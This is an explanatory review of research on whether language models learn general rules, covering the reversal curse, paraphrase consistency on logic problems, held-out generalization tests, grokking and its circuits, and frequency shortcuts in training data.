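Agreement can't show that the shared procedure is general. The invented ensemble's range and last-digit rules don't depend on order, so it answers 643 whichever of 217 and 416 comes first. An ensemble gives different answers to the two orders only if some of its rules cover one order and not the other. Training can also remove that difference in coverage. In *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2024), small models trained from scratch learned that order doesn't matter without seeing every ordering.

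### How much agreement to expect without a shared procedure

Suppose a model answers each of two equivalent forms of a question correctly 80% of the time, and its errors on one form are independent of its errors on the other. It will get both forms right 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. A higher figure doesn't by itself show a shared procedure, because questions also differ in difficulty. If half of them are easy (100% accuracy) and half are hard (60%), accuracy on each form is still 80%. Even without a shared procedure, the model then gets both forms right on all of the easy questions and 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the hard ones, or 68% overall.

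If p is the chance of success on a given question, the same for both forms, then

P(both right) = (average of p)² + variance of p

In the example, the variance is 0.2² = 0.04, which accounts for the extra four points. In the extreme case, the model always succeeds on 80% of the questions and always fails on the rest, so it gets both forms right 80% of the time. Two unrelated methods could produce this result if they failed on the same questions. Researchers can control for difficulty by asking each form many times and estimating p for every question.

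Matching wrong answers are stronger evidence when there are many ways to be wrong. On a true-or-false question, two wrong answers always match, so a match is not evidence of a shared procedure. With three possible answers, two independent wrong answers match half the time if both wrong options are equally likely. Sums of three-digit numbers have well over a thousand possible wrong answers, but some are much more common than others. If half of a model's wrong answers to a sum come from missing the same carry, two independent errors will match at least a quarter of the time. A fixed shared procedure would make them match every time, so a match gives a likelihood ratio of at most 4 in its favor.

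### The reversal curse

The best-known failure on equivalent questions is the reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023. Language models that had learned a fact in the form "A is B" often could not name A when given B. For example, a model could learn that the fictional Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey through Time* and then fail to name the film's director.

Ordinary training makes the reversal curse likely. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) explain that learning to predict the next token in "A is B" makes B more probable after A, but doesn't directly make A more probable after B. They also note that strong models can often reverse a fact when it is in the prompt. Such a model can make the inference but can't retrieve the fact it needs, so the reversal curse is poor evidence that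 a model lacks a general grasp of inverse relations.

Written reasoning partly solves the problem. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) taught Gemini 2.5 Flash new facts and then trained it to reason about them before answering. On pure reversals, the model proposed candidates and checked each one. It scored well above chance, but well below its score when the facts were in the prompt. When this method works, the answers in both directions depend on the same stored fact, but the model recalls one directly and searches for the other.

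The simplest remedy is to add reversed versions of the facts to the training data. Chaudhry and colleagues tried a version of this by having a model generate more training sentences from the whole dataset. This helped with pure reversals, most likely because the new sentences included the test questions. The gain disappeared on a second dataset for which they had generated no such sentences.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, found a remedy that doesn't state the reversed fact directly. They paired names at random to make 100 couples and trained a Llama model with a billion parameters on three questions about each couple. For Alice and Bob, the questions were:

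- What is the name of Alice's husband? (Bob)
- Who is the wife of Alice's husband? (Alice)
- What is the name of Bob? (Bob)

The last two form the "identity bridge", because each leads from a person back to the same person. A model trained only on who each woman's husband was had near-zero accuracy when asked for the wife of Bob. With the bridge added and the first question repeated six times, accuracy rose to about 50%.

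The wording of the bridge was essential. When Ma and colleagues replaced the second question with "What is the name of Alice?", the model never learned the reversed facts and named Bob as his own wife about 60% of the time. The successful wording nearly states the answer, since replacing "Alice's husband" with "Bob" in "the wife of Alice's husband is Alice" gives the reversed fact. The model still had to make that substitution, so it did more than repeat a stored sentence.

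Accuracy was nearly 100% for names of one token, about 50% for two and 10% for three. A rule about husbands and wives shouldn't depend on how many tokens a name has, so many of the remaining failures probably came from retrieving or writing the name. (The one-token names were numbers, such as "34", so length wasn't the only difference.)

### Two entries for one fact

A model that passes a reversal test may have stored the fact twice, once in each direction. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) looked for signs of this in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. They wrote each fact as A > B, where > is the relation from source A to target B. Most facts appeared in both directions during training, so a model could learn that < was the inverse of >. The test facts appeared only as A > B, and the models then had to complete "B <".

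The researchers compared three training objectives:

- Next-token prediction, the usual method, in which a model sees only the text to the left.
- Masked language modeling, in which a network fills in hidden tokens using the text on both sides.
- Next-token prediction with masking, in which a left-to-right model reads a copy of the sentence with some tokens hidden and then learns to write the full sentence.

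Models trained with ordinary next-token prediction scored near zero on all four datasets, and models trained with either kind of masking scored much higher. The table shows reversal accuracy on three of the datasets. The last column is for models trained with masking that never hid the source.

| Dataset | Masked language modeling | Next-token prediction with masking | Source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
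| Symbols (1,000 items, 20 relations) | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons ("femp are more dangerous than glon") | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The fourth dataset was a hierarchy of nonsense categories. On the datasets written in words, the first column comes from BERT-Large and the second from Gemma-3 4B, which is larger and newer, so differences between them may be due to the models rather than the objectives.

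The zeros in the last column are the most informative result, because these models saw the source in every sentence but never had to predict it from the target. Coda-Forno and colleagues then ran a similar experiment without any reversal. They trained a network with masked language modeling on A > B, sometimes hiding the source or the relation but never the target, B. Asked to complete "A >" in the original order, the network scored 0%, even though B had been visible throughout training. It had not learned to produce an item it never had to predict, so a failure to reverse a fact need not be a failure of logic.

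Making the source a prediction target isn't always enough. With masked language modeling on the symbols, the only approach that worked reliably was hiding both the source and the target. The bridge that failed for Ma and colleagues also made Alice an answer during training, but to a question about her own name.

The successful models had learned more than an association between two items. They never answered "femp" when given the false prompt "glon are more dangerous than".

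To see whether both directions used the same stored fact, the researchers compared internal activity at the point where the model produces its answer. Across 20 facts, the activity for a fact differed greatly from the activity for its reverse. In the masked language models, it differed about as much as it did from the activity for an unrelated fact. They also trained a simple classifier to recognize the change in activity from a fact to its reverse. For next-token prediction with masking, the classifier couldn't distinguish this change from the change to an unrelated fact. For masked language modeling, it mostly confused reversals with changes to other facts about the same source.

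Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the results are consistent with two separate entries for each fact. The evidence is indirect, because the classifier could detect only linear patterns and the researchers examined only one type of layer. Both tests could have missed a shared entry that the network reads through a nonlinear step or through attention. Still, the possibility of separate entries is enough to undermine agreement as a test for a shared procedure. Someone who learned German–English and English–German word lists separately would also answer correctly in both directions.

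These models hadn't simply stored both sentences, since training never included "B < A" for the test facts. Jeon and colleagues offer a partial explanation, based on masked diffusion models, which write text by filling in hidden tokens in any order. Filling in the blank in "___ is B" teaches a model to get A from B. In a network with one layer, the amount that B adds to the score of A is

contribution = attention to B × strength of the link from B to A

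With suitable position encoding, the link from B to A doesn't depend on where the words are, although attention does. Training on "___ is B" therefore strengthens the same link that the model needs for "B is ___". The link from A to B is separate. This fits the idea of two entries, one for each direction, if each entry can serve both word orders.

A one-layer masked diffusion model trained only on the forward order answered 43.1% of reversed questions correctly on sequences of ten tokens, while a left-to-right model answered none correctly. Changing how the diffusion model encoded position raised its reversed accuracy from 11.5% to 99.8%, while its forward accuracy stayed above 98%. The facts and the training objective were the same. Agreement between forward and reversed questions can therefore depend on a design choice unrelated to logic. Larger diffusion models still fail some reversals,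 so *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) distinguishes whether a fact is available in a model from whether the model can retrieve it when asked a particular question.

### One structure for both directions

Other networks seem to use one structure in both directions. In *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on 1,000 invented families of ten people each. For half of the families, the training data included all eight relations, such as husband, son and mother. For the other half, the researchers left out the father and mother relations, which the models had to infer from facts about sons and daughters.

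All 27 models were ordinary left-to-right models that used next-token prediction, and all learned the training data perfectly. They differed in weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. With little or no weight decay, every model did badly on the missing facts. With more, some models still failed while others were almost perfect.

Kim and colleagues then tested whether a model's internal states for two people, s and o, fit a bilinear formula in which a matrix M represents the relation between the two people.

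score = sᵀ M o = oᵀ Mᵀ s

A high score means the relation holds. The second form swaps the two people and flips the table along its diagonal (Mᵀ), so one table can serve both a relation and its inverse. In a model that had passed the reversal test, tables fitted to some families identified the right person in other families more than 95% of the time in the best layers. The flipped table for "husband" also worked for "wife", and multiplying the tables for "husband" and "mother" gave one that worked for "father". In a model that had failed the test, accuracy stayed low, often near the one in three expected from guessing among a family's three candidates.

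A network doesn't necessarily use a structure that researchers can read from it, so editing the models provided better evidence. The researchers made 50 edits in each model, each changing who a woman's husband was by adjusting a single layer. The edits almost always worked. The model's answers about the new husband's wife and the children's father usually changed to match in the models that had passed the reversal test, but almost never in the models that had failed it. If two entries were independent, changing one would leave the other as it was.

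Kim and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Coda-Forno and colleagues. Every father in the invented families also appeared as somebody's husband, so the models did have to predict his name during training. The two studies also used different networks and data, and a network may use shared storage for some facts and separate copies for others. Kim and colleagues haven't shown that large models trained on ordinary text form the same structure. But their editing experiment tests sharing better than agreement does, because they changed one answer and checked whether the other changed to match.

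### Twenty ways to restate a logic problem

Retrieval matters less when the question supplies all the facts, as a logic problem does, but it is hard to restate the problem without changing its meaning. Earlier paraphrase tests often replaced words with near-synonyms or rearranged sentences. "My car has four wheels" implies that the speaker owns a car, but "my vehicle has four wheels" doesn't, so a model is right to change its answer about whether the speaker owns a car.

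In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by rewriting problems in formal logic and then translating the changed parts into English. Each problem gave premises and a conclusion, and the model had to say whether the conclusion was true, false or unknown. They wrote 20 rewriting rules that preserve meaning, one of which had no test cases, and sampled 3,091 pairs of original and rewritten problems. The table shows how often six models, told to reason step by step, changed their answers.

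| What the rule changes | Rules | Example | Average share of changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangement of the premises | 5 | Put them in a different order | 16.3% |
| Logical form of a statement | 10 | "All X are Y" becomes "everything is either not X or Y" | 24.8% |
| Names | 2 | "Is a social media application" becomes "has property P" | 33.1% |
| Conclusion | 3 | Add "or five times five equals one" | 33.8% |

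Claude 4.5 Sonnet changed its answer least often (20.8% of pairs) and DeepSeek Reasoner most often (29.4%), with GPT-5.2 at 26.8%. Adding solved examples to the prompt lowered the rate to 18.6% for GPT-5.2 and 20.5% for DeepSeek Reasoner, but slightly raised it for DeepSeek Chat. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models rely on wording and use pattern matching to approximate logic. None of the six models tested is among the leading models of late 2026.

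Zhou and colleagues' own examples give reason for caution. In one, the original problem was whether supervised learning was used, given that machine learning algorithms trained a text summarization model. The language model correctly answered "true". After the researchers replaced the names with symbols, the premise was only that anything bearing a certain relation to the summarization model has a certain property, and the conclusion was that at least one such thing exists. None of the rewritten premises guarantees that, so the language model's new answer, "unknown", was correct, but the researchers count it as a failure.

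Zhou, Fang and Zheng (2026) describe the testing software in a separate paper, also called *LGMT*, and illustrate it with a double negation. But the printed English version has only one "not", which reverses the meaning of the conclusion, so the model was right to change its answer from "true" to "false".

These two cases don't show how common such mistakes are. In an audit of 360 changed answers, Zhou and colleagues found only five false alarms, but people checked only the 54 cases that another AI model had flagged. The audit also compared each rewritten sentence with its rewritten formula, so it could miss cases like the summarization problem, where the original formula didn't capture everything in the original English.

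Reordering the premises avoids translation because every sentence stays the same, and the models still changed 14.8% of their answers. This is better evidence of inconsistency, but the study didn't measure how often a model changes its answer when asked exactly the same question twice. The researchers turned off random sampling for every model except two that didn't support this.

The results also show why agreement needs a baseline. GPT-5.2 got 73.3% of the original problems right and both versions right in 56.8% of pairs. The published figures imply that its accuracy on the rewritten problems was at most 67.1%, so if its answers to the two versions were independent, both would be right in at most 49% of pairs. Some problems being harder than others could easily explain the gap between 49% and 56.8%. For example, if GPT-5.2 always got both versions of half the problems right, and answered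 the other half independently with 47% accuracy on the originals and 34% on the rewritten versions, it would get both versions right in 58% of all pairs.

GPT-5.2 repeated 62% of its wrong answers when the problems were rewritten. If its answers to the two versions were independent, it would have repeated at most 43%. But there are only three possible answers, so a model misled by one version of a problem will often give the same wrong answer to the other. Any errors in the answer key would also cause matching correct answers to be counted as repeated mistakes.

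### Finding the source of a contradiction

A model with a sound procedure for two equivalent questions may still contradict itself because it misread one of them or failed to retrieve a fact. Researchers can test for a retrieval problem by putting the fact in the prompt and checking whether the contradiction disappears. To test for a reading problem, they can ask the model to translate both questions into the same notation before it answers either. They should also repeat each question unchanged, because a model that gives different answers to identical questions will appear to contradict itself on equivalent ones too.

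Swapping the numbers in a sum avoids most of these problems. It requires no translation, the digits and carries are the same in both orders, and the right answer is known. Researchers could choose sums that a model gets right about half the time and ask for each sum 20 times in each order, with random sampling on. They could then compare how often two wrong answers match when they come from the same order and when they come from different orders. This comparison accounts for difficulty and common mistakes because the sums are the same. If wrong answers match less often across orders than within one, part of the model's method depends on which number comes first.

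## Which tests of rule learning hold up when the training data are known?

If a model adds 217 + 416 and 416 + 217 equally well, it may have learned that order doesn't matter, or its training data may have included both sums. Nobody can rule out the second explanation for a model trained on much of the web. Researchers can rule it out when they write or filter the training data themselves, because they can list every example and choose which ones to leave out.

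There are several ways to choose, and success means something different in each.

| What researchers withhold | Example in addition | What success rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 47 + 48, with 47 + 49 still in training | Storing each answer |
| Whole combinations | Every sum of two numbers from 40 to 60 | Copying from very similar sums |
| A symbol in one role | Every sum with a 5 among the numbers added | Learning each digit's behavior separately |
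| Longer problems | All sums of three-digit numbers | Rules that cover only the trained lengths |
| A different mix of the same problems | Sums with many carries, after training on few | Cues that work only in the training mix |

### Perfect scores with a hole in the middle

In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) compared the first two designs. They trained GPT-2 on five kinds of arithmetic problem, including sums of numbers from 0 to 99. After training on a random 70% of the problems, it solved all the remaining ones in every task. The researchers then withheld a square block of problems, such as the 441 sums in which both numbers are from 40 to 60. GPT-2 trained on over 95% of the problems this time, yet it failed in the middle of the block and succeeded only near the edges. When the block was only ten numbers wide, the failures disappeared.

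A noisy version of long addition should be no more likely to fail in the middle of the block than at the edge, since the sums in the middle take no more steps. GPT-2 had also seen all the numbers paired with other numbers. Its failures in the middle are therefore good evidence that it was working out answers from similar sums.

Hu and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to write out each column before answering. This model got 42 + 43 right but failed on 47 + 48, which needs the step 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column. That step never appeared in training, because the ones column never receives a carry and every sum with a 4 in both tens places was in the held-out block. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model reproduces steps it has seen rather than applying a rule.

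This second failure is weaker evidence than the hole, because someone doing long addition with an entry missing from their table of small sums would fail in the same places. GPT-2 didn't work out 4 + 4 + 1 from 4 + 4 and 8 + 1, but it did get 4 + 4 right in the tens column, apparently from seeing it in the ones column. Long addition reuses steps in the same way.

### Withheld combinations that training already covers

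A chain of operations can be missing from the training list and still compute a transformation that training covered. Recoloring a grid and then rotating it, for example, gives the same result as rotating it and then recoloring it. *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (2026) withheld 212 pairs and 300 triples of operations on colored grids, but only 6 of the pairs and 100 of the triples computed a transformation not found anywhere in training. The researchers therefore used the triples to test generalization. Pruthi and colleagues had the same problem with chains of operations on text.

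The training experiments in *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models* used such an overlap to test whether a network can learn that the order of terms doesn't change a sum. The researchers reset GPT-2's weights to remove what it had learned from the web, then trained it on six-term sums that wrap around like hours on a clock. Each test sum had the same terms as a training sum, in a new order.

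With 3,000 training examples of reordered sums, the network learned the training set perfectly but did poorly on new orders. It needed between 10,000 and 20,000 examples to get over 99% of new orders right, so someone who had stopped at 3,000 would have wrongly concluded that it couldn't learn that order doesn't matter. About 1,000 examples were enough for it to learn that adding zero changes nothing. In the version that wraps around at 13, there are nearly three million sequences of six nonzero terms, so even 20,000 examples cover less than 1% of them.

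The researchers also invented an operation that gives each set of terms an arbitrary answer, regardless of their order. No calculation can produce these answers, so the network has to memorize one for each set. It did no better on real addition than on this operation, which suggests that it wasn't adding. It had learned that order doesn't matter and combined this with memorized answers. Its accuracy of over 99% on withheld sums was therefore good evidence that it ignored order, but not that it could add.

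### When the nearest examples give the wrong answer

Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, designed a test that networks can't pass by copying the answers to similar examples. Small networks had to predict how a row of zeros and ones changes over time. A cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbors contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Three cells can form eight patterns, and Gray withheld the answer for one. Changing any single cell in a pattern reverses the answer, so the three patterns closest to the withheld one all have the opposite answer. A majority vote among all seven remaining patterns would also be wrong, by 4 to 3.

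Methods that predict from similarity scored 0% on the missing pattern. The networks recovered it in 8 of 80 short training runs, and in 47 of 60 longer runs on patterns that had failed at first. They could do so because they predicted four time steps in a row, so a wrong guess for the missing pattern caused errors in later cells, which training corrected. On a related rule, none of the ten networks that predicted only one step recovered the missing answers.

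This rules out copying from neighbors more firmly than a withheld block does, but it is weaker evidence of a rule, because the later cells completely determine the missing answer. The network may have filled in the last entry of an eight-line table from indirect evidence. A complete table and the odd-or-even rule give the same answers for all eight possible inputs, so no test on these patterns could tell them apart. Gray claims only that this kind of network can recover an answer it was never shown, and leaves open whether large language models do so in practice.

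### A digit that the model never had to add

Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, withheld a symbol instead of a combination. They trained networks on 10,000 problems such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13, each with two to four single digits. They left out every problem that contained a 0 or had 0 as its answer, but kept problems with answers such as 10. They first trained some of the networks on English text from which they had removed mathematical symbols and nearly all numerals.

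None of the networks could then handle problems with 0, but they learned quickly from a few examples. In a network that had first learned English, including 64 problems with 0 among the 10,000 raised accuracy above 60%, and including 1,024 raised it above 90%. Learning English first roughly halved the number of examples needed.

The researchers also withheld each of the other digits in turn. The digits 4, 5 and 6 were the easiest to generalize to, while 1 and 9 were hard, like 0. In base 8, the hard digits were 0, 1 and 7. The difficulty therefore seems to depend largely on whether a digit is near either end of the range, where it has fewer neighbors, and not only on what zero means.

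The model made two types of error. In the first, the withheld digit was the correct answer and the model wrote something else. In the second, the withheld digit was among the numbers to add or subtract, and the model got the result wrong. For the second type, Zeng and colleagues checked whether the wrong answer would have been right if another digit had replaced the withheld one. The table shows the most common substitutes in one training run, as a share of errors of each type.

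| Withheld digit | Written instead | Treated as, when in the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 (59%) | 4 (41%) |
| 2 | 3 (71%) | 3 (76%) |
| 5 | 6 (52%) | 6 (80%) |
| 7 | 8 (51%) | 6 (89%) |
| 9 | 8 (66%) | 6 (53%) |

When 5 was withheld, 80% of the model's wrong answers to problems containing a 5 were the correct answers to the same problems with a 6 in place of the 5. The model apparently still had a working method of calculation but applied it to the wrong value. That method could be a general algorithm, or a heuristic ensemble whose rules all use the same internal representation of the digit.

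Failing this test is therefore poor evidence against a general algorithm. Rocha and colleagues explain that the test is so hard because a network that represents each item by values fitted to that item has no fitted values for a new item. The first type of error has a simpler explanation, which is that training never required the model to write a 5 as a whole answer. The networks of Coda-Forno and colleagues likewise failed to produce items they had never had to predict.

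### The same logic problems in a different mix

The classic warning about high test scores comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*. They gave simple logic problems to BERT, a network that is small by current standards. Each problem listed some facts ("Alice is smart") and rules ("If smart, evil"), then asked whether a further statement followed. The longest chains of reasoning took six steps. They also set BERT's weights by hand so that it solved every problem, which shows the network was large enough for the task.

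The researchers generated problems in two ways. In "rules first", they picked facts and rules at random and then worked out which statements were true. In "answers first", they decided which statements were true and then picked facts and rules consistent with those choices. Both methods can produce any problem in the set, but with different probabilities. The table shows BERT's accuracy by the number of steps. The last row uses a version of "answers first" altered slightly to give statements more alternative proofs.

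| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Both | Altered answers first | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

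Random guessing would score 50%. The network trained on "answers first" did better on six-step "rules first" problems than on two-step ones. A noisy algorithm should do worse on longer chains, so it doesn't explain these results well. BERT could also learn to solve the failed problems, since training on the other mix made it accurate on them.

Zhang and colleagues traced part of the failure to one cue, the number of rules in a problem. The more rules a problem has, the more statements tend to follow from them. In the "rules first" data, the statement was true in 92.7% of problems with 80 rules but in 49.9% of those with 38. The researchers then rebalanced the training data so that the number of rules no longer predicted the answer in problems with up to 80 rules. Accuracy on six-step "answers first" problems rose from 57.3% to only 68.1%.

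Removing every such cue is impractical because cues combine. Among problems with 15 facts, 90.8% of the statements were true. The share rose to 97.5% among those whose average rule length also fell within a narrow range, and to 99.1% among those that also had exactly 58 rules. Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning to reason from data is difficult in general.

Later work makes that conclusion look too strong, since the cues don't always lead to failure. *Reasoning in Transformers* (2024) repeated the experiment with BERT and found the same failure. But SIP-BART, a network trained differently, scored almost perfectly on all three test sets, whichever set it had trained on.

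### A "perfectly systematic" network

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John", and that neural networks don't explain why. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni said they had met this challenge.

Lake and Baroni trained a small network on 100,000 sets of examples from tiny invented languages. Each language had four words for colored circles and three words that transformed their neighbors, for instance by repeating a circle three times. The network read some translated phrases and then had to translate new ones. For the main test, they withheld one language from training, and one of its color words appeared in the examples only by itself. In the best run, the network got all ten test phrases right, and they called it perfectly systematic.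 People averaged 80.7% on the same task.

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, used 100 random phrases in the same language to test a version of the network that Lake and Baroni had released. They tried each phrase with every pairing of words and colors. The network was always right on 51 phrases, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25.

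One of the failures was a phrase that differed from one in the original test by a single color word. The network translated it correctly in 46% of the pairings. Accuracy was 62% when the color word shown only on its own meant green and 16% when it meant yellow, although a rule about word order shouldn't depend on the color.

Goodale and Mascarenhas report only one response from the original researchers. Lake privately suggested shuffling the examples in case their fixed order was unlucky. Shuffling raised accuracy on that phrase to 64%. Some of the remaining errors fit another way of grouping the words, and counting those as correct raises accuracy to 86%. The order of the examples therefore explains a good part of this failure, but a network with a reliable rule would not depend on it.

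Goodale and Mascarenhas also changed the rules of the language. The network could learn a word that repeats a circle between two and eight times, the range in its training data, but not one that repeats it once or nine times. This confirms Lake and Baroni's earlier statement that their method doesn't automatically extend beyond the kinds of language used in training. A new network trained on shorter and longer rules, but none of length four, also failed to learn length-four rules reliably. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, likewise argue that such networks succeed only in a very narrow setting, if at all.

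The test on 100 random phrases is the strongest part of the critique because the phrases come from the same language the network had supposedly mastered. The results refute the claim that the network is "perfectly systematic", but they are weaker evidence against "human-like", since nobody has tested people on the new phrases.

### Which successes lasted

Success on random examples has been the least reliable evidence of rule learning. In all five of Hu and colleagues' tasks, a model scored perfectly on random examples and then failed on blocks withheld from training. After each of three kinds of training, BERT did well on the mix of logic problems it was trained on but failed on another mix. Lake and Baroni found the same with SCAN, a benchmark of commands such as "walk twice". An ordinary network made no errors on random examples but had error rates of 51% to 100% on three tests with withheld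 words or combinations.

Tests on withheld combinations come next, but a network can pass one and still fail a related test. Lake and Baroni's method cut the error rate on those three SCAN tests to 0.22% or less, but the network then got every command wrong in a test with longer outputs. Their other network passed the test on a withheld language but later failed on more phrases in that language. Passing such a test also means little until someone has checked, as the researchers did with the colored grids, that training didn't cover the combinations in another form.

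Longer problems are a harder test, but a small increase in length isn't enough to show that a network has learned the rule. Barman and colleagues helped networks add slightly longer numbers, but the same networks did much worse with two more digits. Testing on a different mix of the same problems has the best record, because SIP-BART passed and these studies report no later failure, but that is a single case. The withheld-digit test can't be ranked this way, because no network passed it when the digit was 0.

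The ranking also depends on how hard people looked for failures. Zhang and colleagues altered their logic problems after BERT had mastered both original mixes, and Goodale and Mascarenhas wrote their phrases after the network had a perfect score. A similar search might find failures in SIP-BART too.

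## What in the training data leads a model to the rule?

A network can also fail a test and later pass it with no change in its training data. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables of operations such as division modulo 97, where results wrap around at 97. Each number was a separate symbol, so the networks couldn't use the digits. One network trained on half of a table got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 training steps. Its accuracy on the other half stayed close to chance until about step 100,000 and took almost a million steps to catch up. Power and colleagues called this late generalization grokking.

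The networks took longer to generalize when they trained on less data. On a task about reordering five objects, when the training set held 25% to 30% of the table, removing one more percentage point increased the median time to generalize by 40% to 50%. At that rate, removing five points would make it five to eight times as long. For the operation x³ + xy² + y, the networks never generalized within the training limit, even with 95% of the table.

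### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 sums modulo 113. The network represents each number as an angle and adds two numbers by combining their rotations. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 30 goes once around and stops at 17.

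angle of a = 2πka / 113

The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine and combines two angles with a school identity.

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

Each possible answer c then gets a score, which is highest when c is the correct sum.

score of c = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

The total runs over five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which the network learned during training. With only one of them, the best wrong answer would get 99.8% of the right answer's score. With all five weighted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6. When Nanda and colleagues removed any of the five components from the output, the predictions became much worse, but they improved when everything else was removed. The method is a general algorithm for this task, but it has the number 113 built in.

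The table shows when this algorithm appeared. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Epochs | Trained sums | New sums | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Accuracy rises to about 100% | Low accuracy | It memorizes answers |
| 1,400–9,400 | About 100% | Low accuracy | The circuit for rotation forms |
| 9,400–14,000 | About 100% | Accuracy rises to about 100% | The memorized answers fade |

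Accuracy on the trained sums can't distinguish the stages, because the model gives the same answer whether it memorized or calculated it. Nanda and colleagues therefore removed the five components at different points in training and measured the errors on trained sums. Removing them made little difference in the first stage, but caused increasingly large errors as the second stage went on. A test on new sums at epoch 9,000 would have shown only memorization, although most of the circuit for the rule had already formed.

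In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) attribute the switch to weight decay, the penalty on large weights. Memorizing more sums requires larger weights, while the rule needs the same weights however many sums it covers. Above a critical amount of data, the rule therefore needs smaller weights than memorization does. From this explanation they predicted two previously unreported effects, and they found both. A network that had learned the rule lost it again when they continued training on a small enough part of the data. Near the critical amount, a network ended up with a mixture of both methods and got 83% of new problems right. A noisy algorithm could also get that score, but it would make mistakes on trained problems too, which memorized answers prevent.

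Weight decay probably isn't the whole explanation. Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalized without it or a similar constraint, but Power and colleagues' million-step example generalized without weight decay.

### Frequency, then position, then the right answer

In a table of sums, the obvious shortcut is to store the answers. Ordinary text offers many other shortcuts. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, studied questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. France appears about three times as often as Brazil in their source text. A model that picks the more common name, or the name that comes first in the question, will answer France, while a model that compares the areas will answer Brazil.

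They trained models with 163 million parameters from scratch, using two passes over about a billion tokens of natural text mixed with sentences that compare two countries and give the answer. Every 200 steps, they asked the model about each pair of countries in both orders and fitted a logistic regression to its answers.

P(first country) = σ(b + f · log(count₁ / count₂) + v · log(area₁ / area₂))

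σ converts any number into a probability, and the counts are the number of times each name had appeared in training so far. Because every pair appears in both orders, b captures a preference for the first or second position. To measure how much each term matters, Chan and colleagues removed each term in turn and recorded how many percentage points worse the regression became at predicting the model's choices.

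These drops are smaller than one might expect because countries with more common names also tend to be larger (a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales). If both quantities follow a bell curve on those scales, picking the more common name gives the larger country about 71% of the time. Removing area would then lower the regression's accuracy by only about 29 points, even for a model that always chose correctly.

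The next table shows how the strategies changed over 7,560 steps with different shares of task sentences in the training data.

| Task sentences | Frequency | Position | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Peaks at step 200, fades by step 1,000 | Dominates to the end | Near zero |
| 0.01% | The same | Dominates to the end | Near zero |
| 0.1% | The same | A short phase | Emerges around step 2,500 |
| 1% | The same | No phase | Emerges within 1,000 steps, reaches 18 points |

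Coverage may explain part of the threshold between 0.01% and 0.1%. At roughly 20 tokens per sentence, 0.01% is about 5,000 sentences per pass, too few to mention each of the 23,220 pairs even once, while 0.1% is about 50,000 sentences.

The models might have memorized the comparisons, so Chan and colleagues trained another model with 1% task data but withheld a random fifth of the pairs. On those 4,644 pairs, area became about as important as it was on trained pairs. This rules out the possibility that the model stored a separate answer for each pair, at least at 1%. But every country still appeared in other comparisons, so the model could have learned how often each one wins. Brazil, for example, wins almost all of its comparisons. A model that picked the more frequent winner would get most withheld pairs right without storing any areas. Withholding a country from all the task sentences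 would be a harder test, although models this small may not learn its area from ordinary text.

Chan and colleagues also balanced how often countries appeared. In the natural mixture, the most common country appeared 6,800 times as often as the rarest, and in the most balanced one, 11 times as often. Balancing the natural text greatly weakened the frequency phase, and balancing the task sentences as well nearly removed it. This was almost inevitable, because frequency barely helps a model choose between equally common names. More interestingly, area emerged earliest and most strongly in the balanced data. The change in frequency may not be the only cause, because balancing the countries also changed the topics of the text. For people's birth years, balancing the task sentences mattered more, perhaps because ordinary text mentions people less often than countries.

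With natural frequencies, the frequency bias shrank but did not disappear. Late in training, the models were still more accurate when the right answer was the more common name, which is consistent with the frequency effects in finished models.

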